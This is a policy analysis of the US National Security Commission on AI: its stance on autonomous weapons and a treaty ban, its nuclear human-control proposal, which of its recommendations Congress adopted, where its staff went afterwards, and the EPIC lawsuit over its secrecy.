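A commission interested only in beating China might have left these limits out. But they mostly limit the harm that competing could do. The commissioners did not propose giving up any of the American lead to make AI safer, or say how far ahead the country would need to be before it could slow down.

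### Autonomous weapons and the law of war

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The idea is older than modern AI. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) mentions the Phalanx, a gun system that has defended ships for decades, as one of many weapons with autonomous functions.

In 2019, two years before the report, the commissioners denied "glorifying the prospect of AI-enabled warfare" but said that people almost always use new technology to pursue power, according to Breaking Defense (2019). They argued that the United States had to consider adopting AI for war because its rivals were doing so.

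NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, chapter 4 of the 2021 report, begins with the law of war. The commissioners judged that well-designed and well-tested autonomous weapons can comply with it if a human authorizes their use. The law requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and forbids attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military gain. The commissioners thought machines could help distinguish civilians from combatants, but left the judgment about excessive harm to a human commander.

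The 2021 report cites a study of the war in Afghanistan which found that about half of the incidents in which American forces harmed civilians began with someone misidentifying a target. This is a good reason to want better target recognition, but the benefit is limited. If AI halved misidentifications and caused no new errors, the total number of incidents would fall by about a quarter.

A commander could authorize an attack on a group of targets and let the weapon carry out the remaining steps, without approving every shot. The weapon should need further approval more often in a city, where conditions change quickly, than underwater or in space. The commissioners opposed requiring approval for each step because commanders might then choose less precise, unguided weapons and kill more civilians.

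Critics writing in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, thought the commission should have explored the risk to civilians in more depth. Someone who uses an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target. A commander might approve an attack on armored vehicles in a valley without knowing that one of them will be next to a school bus when the weapon fires. The commissioners answered that the commander remains accountable, which settles whom to blame but does not protect the people on the bus. They gave a better answer when they advised asking for authorization more often in cities, although they left the frequency to the military.

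The commission also judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure that American autonomous weapons would be safe and reliable. Since 2012, a Defense Department directive had required senior officials to approve lethal autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and had required more testing after changes to how the weapons operate.

Chapter 4's claim that the procedures already ensure safety is hard to reconcile with chapter 7, to which it refers readers and where the same commissioners called for an entirely new kind of testing. Even on the most charitable reading, in which the directive requires enough testing and chapter 7 explains how to do it, the procedures could not already ensure safety if nobody yet knew how to do that testing. ARI, an advocacy group, wants developers to document known failures and pass certification before they win a contract, because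 it believes the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service.

The commissioners were much less generous about rivals. Russia had sent poorly performing ground robots to Syria, and a Chinese company advertised a drone for export as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. Neither country had published anything like the American directive. It was reasonable not to count on either country having safeguards, although secrecy doesn't prove that they are missing.

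### The refusal of a ban

The commissioners gave three reasons for opposing a global treaty against autonomous weapons. States had discussed the subject at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. A broad definition would cover weapons the United States already had, while a narrow one might miss the weapons that worried people.

The commissioners also thought that nobody could verify compliance. An inspector can count missiles, but two drones may look identical and differ only in their software. To tell them apart, foreign inspectors would need access to the code at short notice, and few states would show an enemy how their weapons work. The 1972 biological weapons treaty is evidence for the commissioners' view, since it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years.

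The commissioners' last reason against a global ban was that they expected Russian and Chinese promises to be "empty ones", so a treaty would mainly restrain law-abiding countries. It could also split the alliance if some members signed and the United States did not. In *Joint Written Testimony* to two House subcommittees on 12 March, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) repeated the conclusion that a global ban was neither feasible nor "currently" in America's interest.

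Campaigners answer that refusing a ban leaves the main danger in place, and the commissioners' own account of that danger helps the campaigners' case. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* notes the commissioners' warning that unchecked use of these weapons around the world could cause wars to escalate by accident. A system might fail, misread a signal, or react to an enemy system in a way that neither side has tested. The fighting could then escalate too fast for anyone to calm it.

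More careful American testing only partly addresses this. The Pentagon can test its own drones thoroughly, but it can't test them against Chinese drones whose software is secret. Each country that fields faster weapons also gives the others a reason to do the same, which adds to the pressure to use untested systems. The commissioners feared that pressure, but they also urged the United States to speed up, which would add to it.

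The commissioners would say that a treaty Russia ignored wouldn't slow Russia down. If they were right, a total ban would have been a poor response to escalation. The argument is weaker against narrower rules, such as a ban on particular kinds of target. NSCAI didn't rule those out, and said that countries might one day regulate specific technologies if they could verify compliance.

### What they proposed instead

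The most important of Chapter 4's five recommendations is that the United States should publicly declare that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to make the same pledge. AI could still help with early warning. Reports suggested that Russia had once installed a "dead hand" system to automate a nuclear launch, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had been reluctant to say that their government would make the pledge.

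Nobody could verify this promise either, so why would it be worth more than a ban? The commissioners replied that it could still be stabilizing, and described the situation as a "classic prisoner's dilemma". That seems to be the wrong game. They expected a country to have less reason to automate its nuclear forces if it believed that its rivals weren't doing so, which is what game theorists call an assurance game. With some invented numbers, where higher is better, the results for one country might be:

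| | Rival keeps humans in charge | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps humans in charge | 4 | 1 |
| Automates | 3 | 2 |

Here the best choice is to copy the rival. If the rival keeps humans in charge, doing the same gives 4 and automating gives 3, so a believable promise can hold without inspectors. In a prisoner's dilemma, automating alone would score higher than mutual restraint, for example if the bottom left were 5 instead of 3. Automating would then be better whatever the rival did, so a promise to keep humans in charge would be worthless.

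The chapter's argument rests mostly on this distinction. The commissioners thought every country would prefer restraint on nuclear launch if others showed it, but that Russia and China would cheat on battlefield weapons. That is plausible, since a machine that starts a nuclear war by mistake is a disaster for its owner too. But even in the assurance game a promise is weak evidence, because a country that secretly plans to automate still prefers a rival that doesn't (a payoff of 3 instead of 2). In an endnote the commissioners also admitted that a leader might automate because he trusts machines more than his own officers, and no pledge would remove that motive.

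The second recommendation was for the United States to talk with Russia and China about how AI might turn a crisis into a war. It already had a security dialogue with Russia in which the two sides could discuss this. China had resisted an equivalent for nearly a decade but seemed to be growing more interested. The three countries might eventually agree on rules for encounters between autonomous systems, modeled on the American and Soviet navies' 1972 agreement to avoid incidents at sea. They might also build in "tripwires" that stop a conflict from escalating without a human decision.

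Third, the commissioners wanted the United States and its allies to write international standards for developing, testing and using these weapons. Officials would also use the meetings on these standards to encourage allies to modernize their forces and to warn them against joining a ban.

The other two recommendations were for research. One was on ways to verify compliance, such as having a weapon keep a tamper-proof record of its operations that inspectors could check if they suspected a violation. This is the most constructive part of the chapter, because success would remove one of the commissioners' objections to a treaty. The other was on ways to stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming a weapon. The commissioners were willing to consider sharing these methods with Russia and China, as the United States had shared nuclear locks with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. They set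 the sensible condition that the technology should prevent accidents without making the other side's weapons much better.

This passage of the 2021 report mentions "loss of control," but its examples are about weapons reaching the wrong hands or escalating a conflict by accident. It does not discuss a weapon that pursues its own goals and resists correction.

### The decision in Geneva

At the United Nations talks that the commissioners had followed, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on 21 November 2026 to develop rules by 2028. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reported that about 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, but large arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding. Any of the convention's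 128 members can block a decision. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings.

Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, said the delay put civilians at risk. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' claims that drones able to choose and strike targets on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale.

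The commissioners had predicted that Russia would not accept meaningful limits, and its conduct in Geneva is consistent with that. This is only limited evidence for their advice, because the United States also opposed binding rules, as they had recommended, so nobody knows whether American backing for such rules would have isolated Russia. Most countries were also willing to start work on rules without first solving the problems of definition and verification, though they may end up with the sort of voluntary standards the commission favored.

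Some observers now want to negotiate outside the convention, where Russia would have no veto. This could cause the split between allies that the commissioners feared. In March 2021, the commissioners noted that no country with a defense treaty with the United States had backed a ban. Belgium, a NATO member, was one of seven countries that proposed negotiations in Geneva on rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control.

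## Which recommendations became law or policy

The commission's main proposal on nuclear weapons, that humans should control the decision to use them, became American policy within two years. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control that decision. Neither country had to spend money or give up an advantage. Most of the commission's other advice required a new law, a budget or a reorganized department, and much less of it was adopted unchanged.

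### From memo to statute

In *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023), an event transcript from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), Schmidt says that early on he asked a friend who had written a doctorate on commissions why they fail. The friend said that people write a nice report, everyone admires it, and nothing happens. The commission therefore wrote bills itself and tried to get them into the annual defense authorization act.

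The commission's first chance to get its recommendations into law was the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2021. Congress passed the act in December 2020 and completed its override of Trump's veto on January 1, 2021. The commission's final report came out two months later, so anything Congress took from the commission came from its earlier memos. *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021), an article in WIRED, reports that the commission counted 19 of its recommendations in the act. The law also included the National AI Initiative Act, which set up the National AI Initiative Office. The defense act for fiscal 2022, signed in December 2021, was the first that could draw on the final report.

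| Proposal | What Congress did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the rank of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center | 2021 defense act: its director reports to the deputy secretary | Close |
| A committee on emerging technology, with defense and intelligence officials as its three chairs | 2021 defense act: the secretary may set one up, with defense officials only | Partial |
| A list of administrative jobs for AI to do | 2021 defense act: the Pentagon must identify at least five uses in areas such as personnel and finance | Fairly close |
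| Performance goals for "AI readiness" | 2022 defense act: the Pentagon must set goals and ways to measure them | Close |
| Shared computing and data for AI researchers | National AI Initiative Act: a task force to plan it | Partial |
| A separate National Technology Foundation | CHIPS and Science Act: a technology directorate inside the National Science Foundation | Partial |
| Subsidies for chip plants, including a 40% tax credit | CHIPS and Science Act: $39 billion in incentives and a 25% credit, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025 | Close |
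| $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research by 2026 | CHIPS and Science Act: higher spending limits for science, which later budgets did not fill | Poor |
| A Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president | Nothing in these acts | None |
| A university to train technologists for government | Nothing in these acts | None |

Apart from the chip subsidies, the measures that closely match the commission's recommendations cost little. They changed reporting lines or required the Pentagon to put something in writing. Bajraktari seems to have expected this. In March 2021 he told Defense Daily that the commission had about six months to see some of the "low-hanging fruit" carried out, and hoped that the White House and Congress would take up the larger proposals.

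Congress adopted only part of the commission's recommendation for a committee on emerging technology. The commissioners wanted a senior intelligence official to be one of the three chairs, because they thought defense and intelligence agencies were planning separately. Congress left that official out and made the committee optional. By a lenient standard the recommendation was still adopted, but the commissioners disagreed and asked Congress in their 2021 report to correct it.

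The recommendations on research funding did worse. The main requests of March 2021, as listed by HSToday, were to double non-defense AI research spending every year until it reached $32 billion, create the technology foundation, triple the number of national AI research institutes and build a national research infrastructure. In late 2023 Bajraktari thanked senators for passing "many of our legislative recommendations" and asked them again for the $32 billion, the shared research resource and the technology council. He also asked Congress to fully fund the science half of the CHIPS and Science Act, which only authorized spending and needed a separate appropriation to supply the money.

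The executive branch followed the proposal on chipmaking machines fairly closely. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to new restrictions in early 2023, a few months after the United States imposed its own. American officials had been pressing the Dutch to block the most advanced machines before the commission wrote anything about them.

### What happened to the testing proposals

The National AI Initiative Act gave NIST two years to produce a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, which NIST published in January 2023. Organizations that follow it assign responsibility for AI risks, work out how a system will be used, measure how well it performs, and then act on what they find. The framework only partly fulfills the recommendation in the commission's 2021 report. The commissioners wanted NIST to supply and regularly update the measures and tools, but the framework mostly leaves each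 organization to choose its own.

The framework is still voluntary. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The plan also called for more research on robustness and interpretability and better ways of evaluating AI, which is close to what chapter 7 recommended.

The Defense Department turned the testing proposals into tools and manuals. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which absorbed the Joint AI Center in 2022, built a shared library of software for testing AI models. In December 2024 the department's independent testing office issued a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. This was progress on the "entirely new type" of testing that the commissioners wanted. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the testing office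 from 94 staff to 46, leaving fewer people to check that the manual is followed.

The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires a Pentagon team to write a standard method for assessing AI models by the middle of 2027, and the Pentagon must apply it to its major AI systems by the start of 2028. The commission had asked for a common testing framework in July 2020, more than seven years before that second deadline. Section 1513 of the act addresses attacks on AI systems. ARI describes it as a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that the military buys.

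Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions in the Annual US Defense Policy Bill* raises doubts about safeguards of this kind. Words like "efficacy" and "safety" are general, and officials can satisfy them by ticking boxes unless somebody turns them into concrete specifications. The commission's Key Considerations had the same weakness, since they set no minimum test result.

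The commission also proposed full-time senior officials in charge of responsible AI. According to *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security*, Congress was considering this proposal in November 2021 for the next defense act, along with formal assessments of the risks to privacy and civil liberties from AI systems that involve Americans. The Pentagon had already acted on its own in May 2021, when Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued an order on responsible AI. A plan in June 2022 then assigned work to responsible-AI leads across the department. In October 2024 the Biden administration told the national security agencies to appoint chief AI officers, but their role was not quite the one the commissioners described, because it included promoting AI as well as managing its risks.

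In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. It also required officials to write contracts that let the military use AI for any lawful purpose. The commissioners had also asked senior officials to accept more risk, but they had demanded more testing as well.

The government never created the standing body of experts that was supposed to advise agencies from within the National AI Initiative Office. The closest equivalent is a task force that the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024 with specialists from the defense, energy, homeland security and health departments. It tests companies' most capable models for dangers to national security, mainly misuse such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. It does not assess the reliability of agencies' own software, such as target-recognition systems.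 The National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress created in the same law as the initiative office, consists of outsiders who advise the president.

On advanced AI, the 2026 defense act goes further than anything the commission proposed. The act, which became law in December 2025, kept the steering committee on AGI and other advanced systems. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and they must report to Congress in early 2027 on where the technology is heading, what rivals are doing, and how the military should adopt and oversee it. According to Lawfare, an earlier version of the bill defined these systems as having "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". In 2020, the commission proposed a technology committee led by the same two officials. But none of its recommendations gave an agency the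 job of preparing for AGI, so there is little basis for crediting it with the steering committee.

### How much was adopted?

Published tallies vary widely. The commission counted 19 recommendations in the 2021 defense act. In June 2023, Schmidt said at the FDD event that "something like two-thirds" of the legislation his staff had drafted was now in the defense act. Another published figure is that Congress and the executive branch had acted on about 20% of the recommendations by December 2024. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), a newsletter item in The Batch, says that Congress wrote the recommendations into more than 190 laws in a single year.

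The last of these is almost certainly a mistake for 19, the number that the commission's former spokesperson, Tara Rigler, gave the same newsletter. The defense act that President Biden signed on 27 December 2021 was only the 81st law enacted by the Congress that began that January.

People usually attribute the 20% figure to two documents. One, a Stanford summary of the 2022 defense act, can't support it because it covers a single law from three years earlier. The other, the December 2024 report of a bipartisan House task force on AI, mainly lists the task force's own findings and recommendations and was not meant to evaluate an earlier commission. Without a list of which recommendations count as adopted, and why, the 20% is better treated as a rough guess.

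The figure may still be roughly right, and it needn't contradict Schmidt's, because he counted only recommendations with draft bills. That left out most of those addressed to agencies. If a hypothetical commission made 100 recommendations and drafted bills for 30 of them, and Congress passed 20 of those bills, the chairman could truthfully say that two-thirds of the commission's legislation became law, even though 80% of its recommendations did not.

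The total number of recommendations is also uncertain. Sheriff and Halm (2021), two lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, put the number in the 2021 report at more than 100, over half of them relevant to the House Armed Services Committee. The 19 came from the 2020 memos, so dividing it by the 100 from the later report would be a mistake. The result would be 19%, which is suspiciously close to the figure in circulation.

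Other bodies' recommendations are also hard to count. The Future of Defense Task Force, a group of House members who studied defense modernization in 2020, made 14 recommendations, or 55 counting their parts, according to its *Future of Defense Taskforce Implementation Report* (2023). In January 2021, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2021), which Congress created in the same act as the AI commission, announced that the 2021 defense act contained 27 provisions drawn from 25 of its recommendations. FDD's *Recipe for Success* (2025), a study of how that commission worked, gives 22.

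The cyber commission is a useful comparison because its successor, which FDD hosts, grades every recommendation every year. In FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025), 35% of the original 82 recommendations are graded "implemented", 34% "nearing implementation" and 17% "on track", on a scale that runs down to "significant barriers". The commission's success rate is therefore 35%, 69% or 86%, depending on which grades count as success. Thirteen days earlier, in the study of the commission's methods, FDD had written that three-quarters of the recommendations "have been implemented".

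The share of recommendations with the top grade had fallen from 48% the year before. A government can undo a reform after it has been counted, so a tally is accurate only as of its date. The AI commission, whose mission the Special Competitive Studies Project took over, has no comparable scorecard. A public list grading each recommendation would have been more useful than Schmidt's estimate from memory.

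The political scientist Jordan Tama's study of 51 national security commissions provides a rough standard for success. FDD cites his work for the finding that commissions set up without a crisis see about 31% of their recommendations fully adopted, compared with about half for those set up after one. If the 20% counted only full adoption, the AI commission did worse than the average for commissions set up without a crisis, and much worse if it included partial adoption. Schmidt's two-thirds can't be compared with Tama's figures because Schmidt chose the proposals that had the best chance of adoption.

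One possible reason is that the cyber commission included four sitting members of Congress, who could sponsor its bills themselves. Its staff told FDD that having subcommittee chairmen on the commission made the big difference. None of the AI commission's 15 members sat in Congress, so they had to persuade legislators to sponsor their bills.

### Did the commission cause any of it?

A provision may resemble one of the commission's recommendations because both came from the same source. Evidence that the commission caused it would be that nobody had proposed it earlier, that its wording follows the commission's draft, or that the members of Congress responsible for it said they got it from the commission.

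Some of the commission's ideas were in bills before the commission recommended them. Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner introduced a bill with a 40% tax credit for chip plants in June 2020, nine months before the commission recommended the same rate. Another bill from that spring included a technology directorate in the National Science Foundation. The National AI Initiative Act grew out of a Senate bill of May 2019 and a House bill of early March 2020, both introduced before the commission made its first recommendations at the end of that March. Martin Heinrich, whom Bajraktari later thanked for leading the effort to act on the commission's strategy, had sponsored the Senate bill before that strategy existed.

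Two commissions have taken credit for the idea of a State Department cyberspace bureau, though the department had the idea first. Rigler told The Batch that the department formed the bureau in January 2021 in response to NSCAI's concerns. But NSCAI's own recommendation, in July 2020, described the bureau as one "which the Department has already proposed". At the 2023 event Representative Mike Gallagher, who had co-chaired the cyber commission, listed the bureau's replacement among that commission's successes.

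The commission may still have influenced these laws. Many bills sit in committee for years, and an endorsement from 15 prominent people of both parties could help one through. But that influence is very hard to measure, and the people best placed to describe it, the commissioners and their critics, have different reasons to exaggerate it. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told WIRED that she had seen a conflicted body "writing policy and legislation from the sidelines". She, too, was assuming that Congress followed the commission's advice.

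The evidence of NSCAI's influence is better for the smaller provisions on the workforce and the Pentagon's organization. While the 2021 defense act was still in Congress, NSCAI testified that its proposals were in both the House and Senate versions. The commissioners thanked James Langevin and Elise Stefanik, the leaders of the relevant House subcommittee, for advancing them, especially those on an "AI-ready workforce". Some of these ideas are so specific that they probably came from the commission, such as testing recruits for computational thinking and training human resources staff to find AI talent, both of which The Batch mentions. However, Stefanik had been the main force behind creating the commission, so it didn't have to win her over.

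Ready-made legislative text helped recommendations become law. Gallagher said that making things easy for members of Congress is "usually a good maneuver". Mark Montgomery, who directed the cyber commission's staff, told FDD that the pandemic had disrupted ordinary lobbying in 2020, so finished bills like his were among the easiest for Congress to take up. The AI commission was offering draft provisions for the same act at the same time, so it presumably benefited too.

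Three proposals closely associated with the commission had few other allies: the technology council, the government university and the part-time reserve corps of technologists. Congress put none of them in the defense acts for 2021 or 2022. The large proposals that succeeded already had sponsors. This suggests that the commission could get small, specific changes into a bill that was going to pass anyway, but couldn't persuade Congress to adopt an expensive idea it didn't already like.

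The commission's influence is clearest in AI safety policy. The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed as part of the defense act for fiscal 2023, cited the commission's Key Considerations by name and directed the White House budget office to consider them when writing rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The office's March 2024 rules required agencies to test AI before using it where it could affect people's safety or rights. The Trump administration replaced those rules in April 2025 but kept a similar requirement for "high-impact" uses. Both sets of rules exempt national security systems, for which the commission wrote the Key Considerations.

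## Where the commission's staff and members went

After the commission closed in October 2021, its former staff and members could still press for its recommendations, either from the Special Competitive Studies Project or from jobs in government. Two years later, about two-fifths of the commission's former staff were working for the project. They included all of the commission's senior managers but only a fifth of its researchers.

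### Matching the two lists

The 2021 and 2023 reports both name the people who worked on them. NSCAI's *Staff List* has 44 staff, and SCSP's *Generative AI* lists 46 executives and staff. Seventeen people are on both lists, which is 39% of the commission's staff and 37% of the project's.

Two entries count as the same person here if their first names and surnames match, allowing for nicknames, so Michael J. Lueptow matches Mike Lueptow. The count excludes commissioners, outside contributors, interns and research assistants. Two of the commission's interns, Ariana Orne and Katie Stolarczyk, had joined the project's staff by 2023. With interns and research assistants included, the overlap is 19 people, or 28% of the commission's list and 30% of the project's.

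The project employs two people named Bajraktari, so matching by surname alone would produce an error. Yll Bajraktari, whose first name the project usually spells Ylli, was the commission's executive director and is now the project's chief executive. Ylber Bajraktari, the project's vice president for policy, is not on the commission's list. He previously spent 13 years at the Defense Department and the White House and then worked for Goldman Sachs.

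The project also printed a staff list in its *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022) and keeps a staff page on its website. The table shows how many people from each part of the commission were at the project on each date.

| Group at the commission | Staff in 2021 | At the project, September 2022 | At the project, September 2023 | At the project, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
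| Executives | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Legislative affairs | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Senior advisors | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Research and analysis | 29 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Operations and legal | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 44 | 17 | 17 | 13 |

Nearly all of the commission's managers moved to the project together, and they have stayed for five years. In 2023 the project had 11 of the commission's 15 non-research staff but only six of its 29 researchers. Those who moved included the people who had run the commission's office, dealt with Congress and spoken to the press.

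The researchers may have left to return to earlier jobs rather than because of any disagreement. Government departments had lent some of them to the commission, and three were serving military officers. NSCAI also thanked its full-time staff, many of whom it said had stepped away from important jobs.

In 2022 the project listed two of the commission's researchers, Michael Garris and Kevin McGinnis, as advisers. Garris later joined its staff. The project also employed a third researcher, Christie Lawrence, as a research assistant and thanked three more for their support.

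The share of the project's staff who had worked for the commission fell from 44% in 2022 to 29% in mid-2026 as the project hired other people.

### Who ran what

Yll Bajraktari, Michael Gable and Angela Ponmakha made up the project's executive team in 2023. Gable had been the commission's chief of staff and is now the project's chief operating officer. Ponmakha, who ran the commission's operations, is now chief of staff. The commission's general counsel, Michael Lueptow, became the project's legal director, and its communications director, Tara Rigler, does the same job at the project. Both members of the commission's legislative team, Brandon McKee and Jenilee Keefe Singer, now handle the project's government affairs. The commission had relied on them to get its draft provisions into defense bills, so they already knew the congressional staff when they joined the project.

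Some of the people who went from the commission to the project had ties older than the commission. SCSP's *Ylli Bajraktari* says that Bajraktari had worked for Robert Work at the Pentagon before Work became the commission's vice chair. Gable had run operations for the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel that Schmidt chaired.

Rama Elluru handles AI governance at the project. She was an administrative judge at the Patent and Trademark Office, which lent her to the commission, where she worked on responsible AI and intellectual property. The Org's *Rama G. Elluru* lists her earlier title at the project as senior director for society and intellectual property. The project's Society panel wrote the governance chapter of the 2023 report, and the project also published a summary of the chapter, SCSP's *Governance of Generative AI* (2023).

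Elluru is also the main link between the commission's work on reliability and the project. She wrote the Key Considerations with Eric Horvitz, Jessica Young and Chuck Howell. Horvitz became an adviser to the project, and Young was among the people it thanked in 2022. Howell was on its staff in 2022 but not in 2023. By the time the project wrote about generative AI, Elluru was the only one of the four on its staff.

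Justin Lynch, another of the commission's research directors, ran the project's defense work. His publications from this period include a report for the project, "Offset-X: Closing the Deterrence Gap and Building the Future Joint Force", and an article urging the Pentagon to change its approach to technology (Lynch, 2023). Ylber Bajraktari oversees the project's defense and intelligence work as vice president.

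The project's technology staff included both people from the commission and newcomers. PJ Maykish, an Air Force colonel who had led the commission's classified research, is listed first among the staff in SCSP's *Platforms Panel Interim Panel Report* (2023). David Lin, who now leads the technology work, came from the State Department and the CIA, where he specialized in China and technology.

In August 2026, SCSP's *Who We Are* listed four people with titles in defense, four in government affairs, two in nuclear fusion and one, Elluru, in governance. Nobody's title mentioned safety. Job titles are a crude measure, since someone in defense might work entirely on testing. Still, the project has expanded into new technologies without visibly adding to its governance staff.

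Seven of the 15 commissioners have also been involved in the project. They are Schmidt, Work and five of its current and former advisers: Mignon Clyburn, Chris Darby, José-Marie Griffiths, Horvitz and Andrew Moore. James Langevin, the former congressman who helped to advance the commission's proposals, is an adviser too.

The newer advisers include Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In 2024 he argued that the United States must reach superintelligence before China and that nobody yet knows how to control such systems.

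### Posts in government

In 2021, before joining the project, Maykish went to the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and military policy for the president. Foresight Institute gives his title there as director for technology competition, and SCSP says he established the council's portfolio on technology competition with China.

Christopher McGuire, another of the commission's researchers, later held a more senior post there. The Council on Foreign Relations biography *Chris McGuire*, almost certainly about the same man, describes him as deputy senior director for technology and national security from 2022 to 2024. In that job he coordinated all government policy on AI, semiconductors and technology competition with China.

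Of the former staff, McGuire held the post closest to the federal response to AI in 2023. That year NIST published its risk framework, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and President Biden issued an executive order on AI. The biography doesn't describe particular decisions, so it doesn't show which parts of that response he shaped or whether he wanted them stricter. It does show that the council gave AI policy and competition with China to the same official. He has since left government. In November 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations announced in *CFR Welcomes Chris McGuire as Senior Fellow for China and Emerging Technologies* that he would study how to preserve American leadership in AI and chips, including through export controls.

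Lynch worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy between his time at the commission and at the project. According to the Atlantic Council, he worked there on developing a national AI workforce, about which the commission had made many recommendations. He has since left the project, and Georgetown University's *Justin Lynch* describes him as the deployment lead for a defense technology company.

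Keefe Singer was a senior adviser on AI policy at NIST before she joined the project. Her biography gives no dates for that job, so it doesn't show whether she worked on the risk framework.

Seth Center is the best-documented case. According to Sunnylands' *Dr. Seth Center*, he led the writing of the 2021 report and then advised the project. In January 2023 the State Department opened an office for critical and emerging technology, and FedScoop's *State Department launches special envoy focused on diplomacy and emerging tech* reported that Center would build it up as deputy envoy. He later became acting envoy. He reported to Deputy Secretary Wendy Sherman through Nate Fick, the ambassador for cyberspace. The project had listed Fick as an adviser a few months earlier and has since listed Sherman too.

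The office's purpose resembled the project's. In March 2023, the U.S. Department of State's *Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* described the office's mission as an international strategy that "furthers its competitive advantages" across a "constellation" of technologies. While Center was on its staff, the project had used the same metaphor repeatedly in its September 2022 report. That suggests he brought the project's way of thinking with him. But he had also worked on technology strategy at the State Department before, and the word may have been in fashion.

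In May 2024, Center and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council led the American side at the first US–China government talks on AI, in Geneva, where the two delegations discussed the technology's risks. Center had led the writing of the 2021 report, which called for dialogue with China as one of its limits on the rivalry.

In April 2023, US Central Command, the Defense Department command that directs American forces in the Middle East, named Moore, one of the commissioners, its first adviser on AI, robotics and cloud computing. He also co-chaired the project's task force on generative AI that year.

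### Matheny and the limits of career evidence

Jason Matheny is not among the project's listed advisers. In his 2007 paper "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction", he argued that preventing extinction could be worth a great deal because of the future lives at stake. He later directed IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, and founded CSET at Georgetown. In March 2021 he joined the White House, where he led policy on technology and national security. He became president of RAND, a large policy research organization, in July 2022.

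Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. In December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft these reporting requirements. In a recording of a staff meeting obtained by Politico, Matheny said that national security officials were worried about catastrophic risk from future AI and had asked RAND for analysis. He said the results had informed both the order and new export controls. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

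Matheny, a former commissioner outside both government and the project, seems to have had more effect on federal rules for the riskiest models than anyone on the project's staff is documented to have had. He and Schmidt spent the next few years very differently, although they had served on the same commission and signed the same report.

The contrast with the project is one of emphasis, though. Matheny's White House job was largely about technological rivalry, and the title of his March 2023 testimony to a Senate committee referred to both national security and competitiveness. Neither his résumé nor RAND's help with export controls, which can serve both goals, settles which mattered more to him.

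People who have worked together have access to one another, but they don't necessarily share the same views. Center could call his former colleagues at the project, but his biography doesn't show that he did. If people at the project do hold similar views, it may have hired those who already agreed with it, or they may have adopted its views after they arrived. Many may have joined only because they needed a job when the commission closed.

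The careers that can be traced probably also make the commission's former staff look more influential than they were as a group. Twenty-three of the commission's 44 staff appear on neither the 2022 nor the 2023 list of the project's staff and research assistants. One of them, McGuire, is easy to trace because he rose high enough for a think tank to publish his biography. A colleague who returned to an ordinary job at the Pentagon would leave much less of a public record.

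## Court rulings, investments and funding

The public could not attend any of the commission's meetings until July 2020, sixteen months after it began work. By then the commissioners had sent Congress an interim report and a first set of recommendations. A lawsuit opened the meetings but revealed much less about the commissioners' investments. Several commissioners, including the chair, had money or jobs in the industry they were advising on.

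### The suit over secrecy

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, asked the Defense Department for the commission's records in February 2019 and asked the commission itself that September. It sued sixteen days after the second request. According to EPIC's history of the case, the full commission held five closed meetings up to January 2020. A commentator quoted in Lawfare complained that outsiders knew only that the members had met.

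EPIC relied mainly on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request documents that an agency already has. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires bodies that advise the executive branch to announce their meetings, open them to the public, and publish their papers without waiting for a request.

In December 2019 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the commission was an "agency" subject to FOIA. The court's reason was that FOIA defines "agency" to include any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had used the same words to create the commission. The act that created the commission also exempted the Cyberspace Solarium Commission from FOIA by name, so Congress evidently knew how to write an exemption. Government lawyers argued that a body that only gives advice shouldn't count as an agency. Judge Trevor McFadden replied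 that earlier courts had made that exception for offices inside the White House, and the commission wasn't one.

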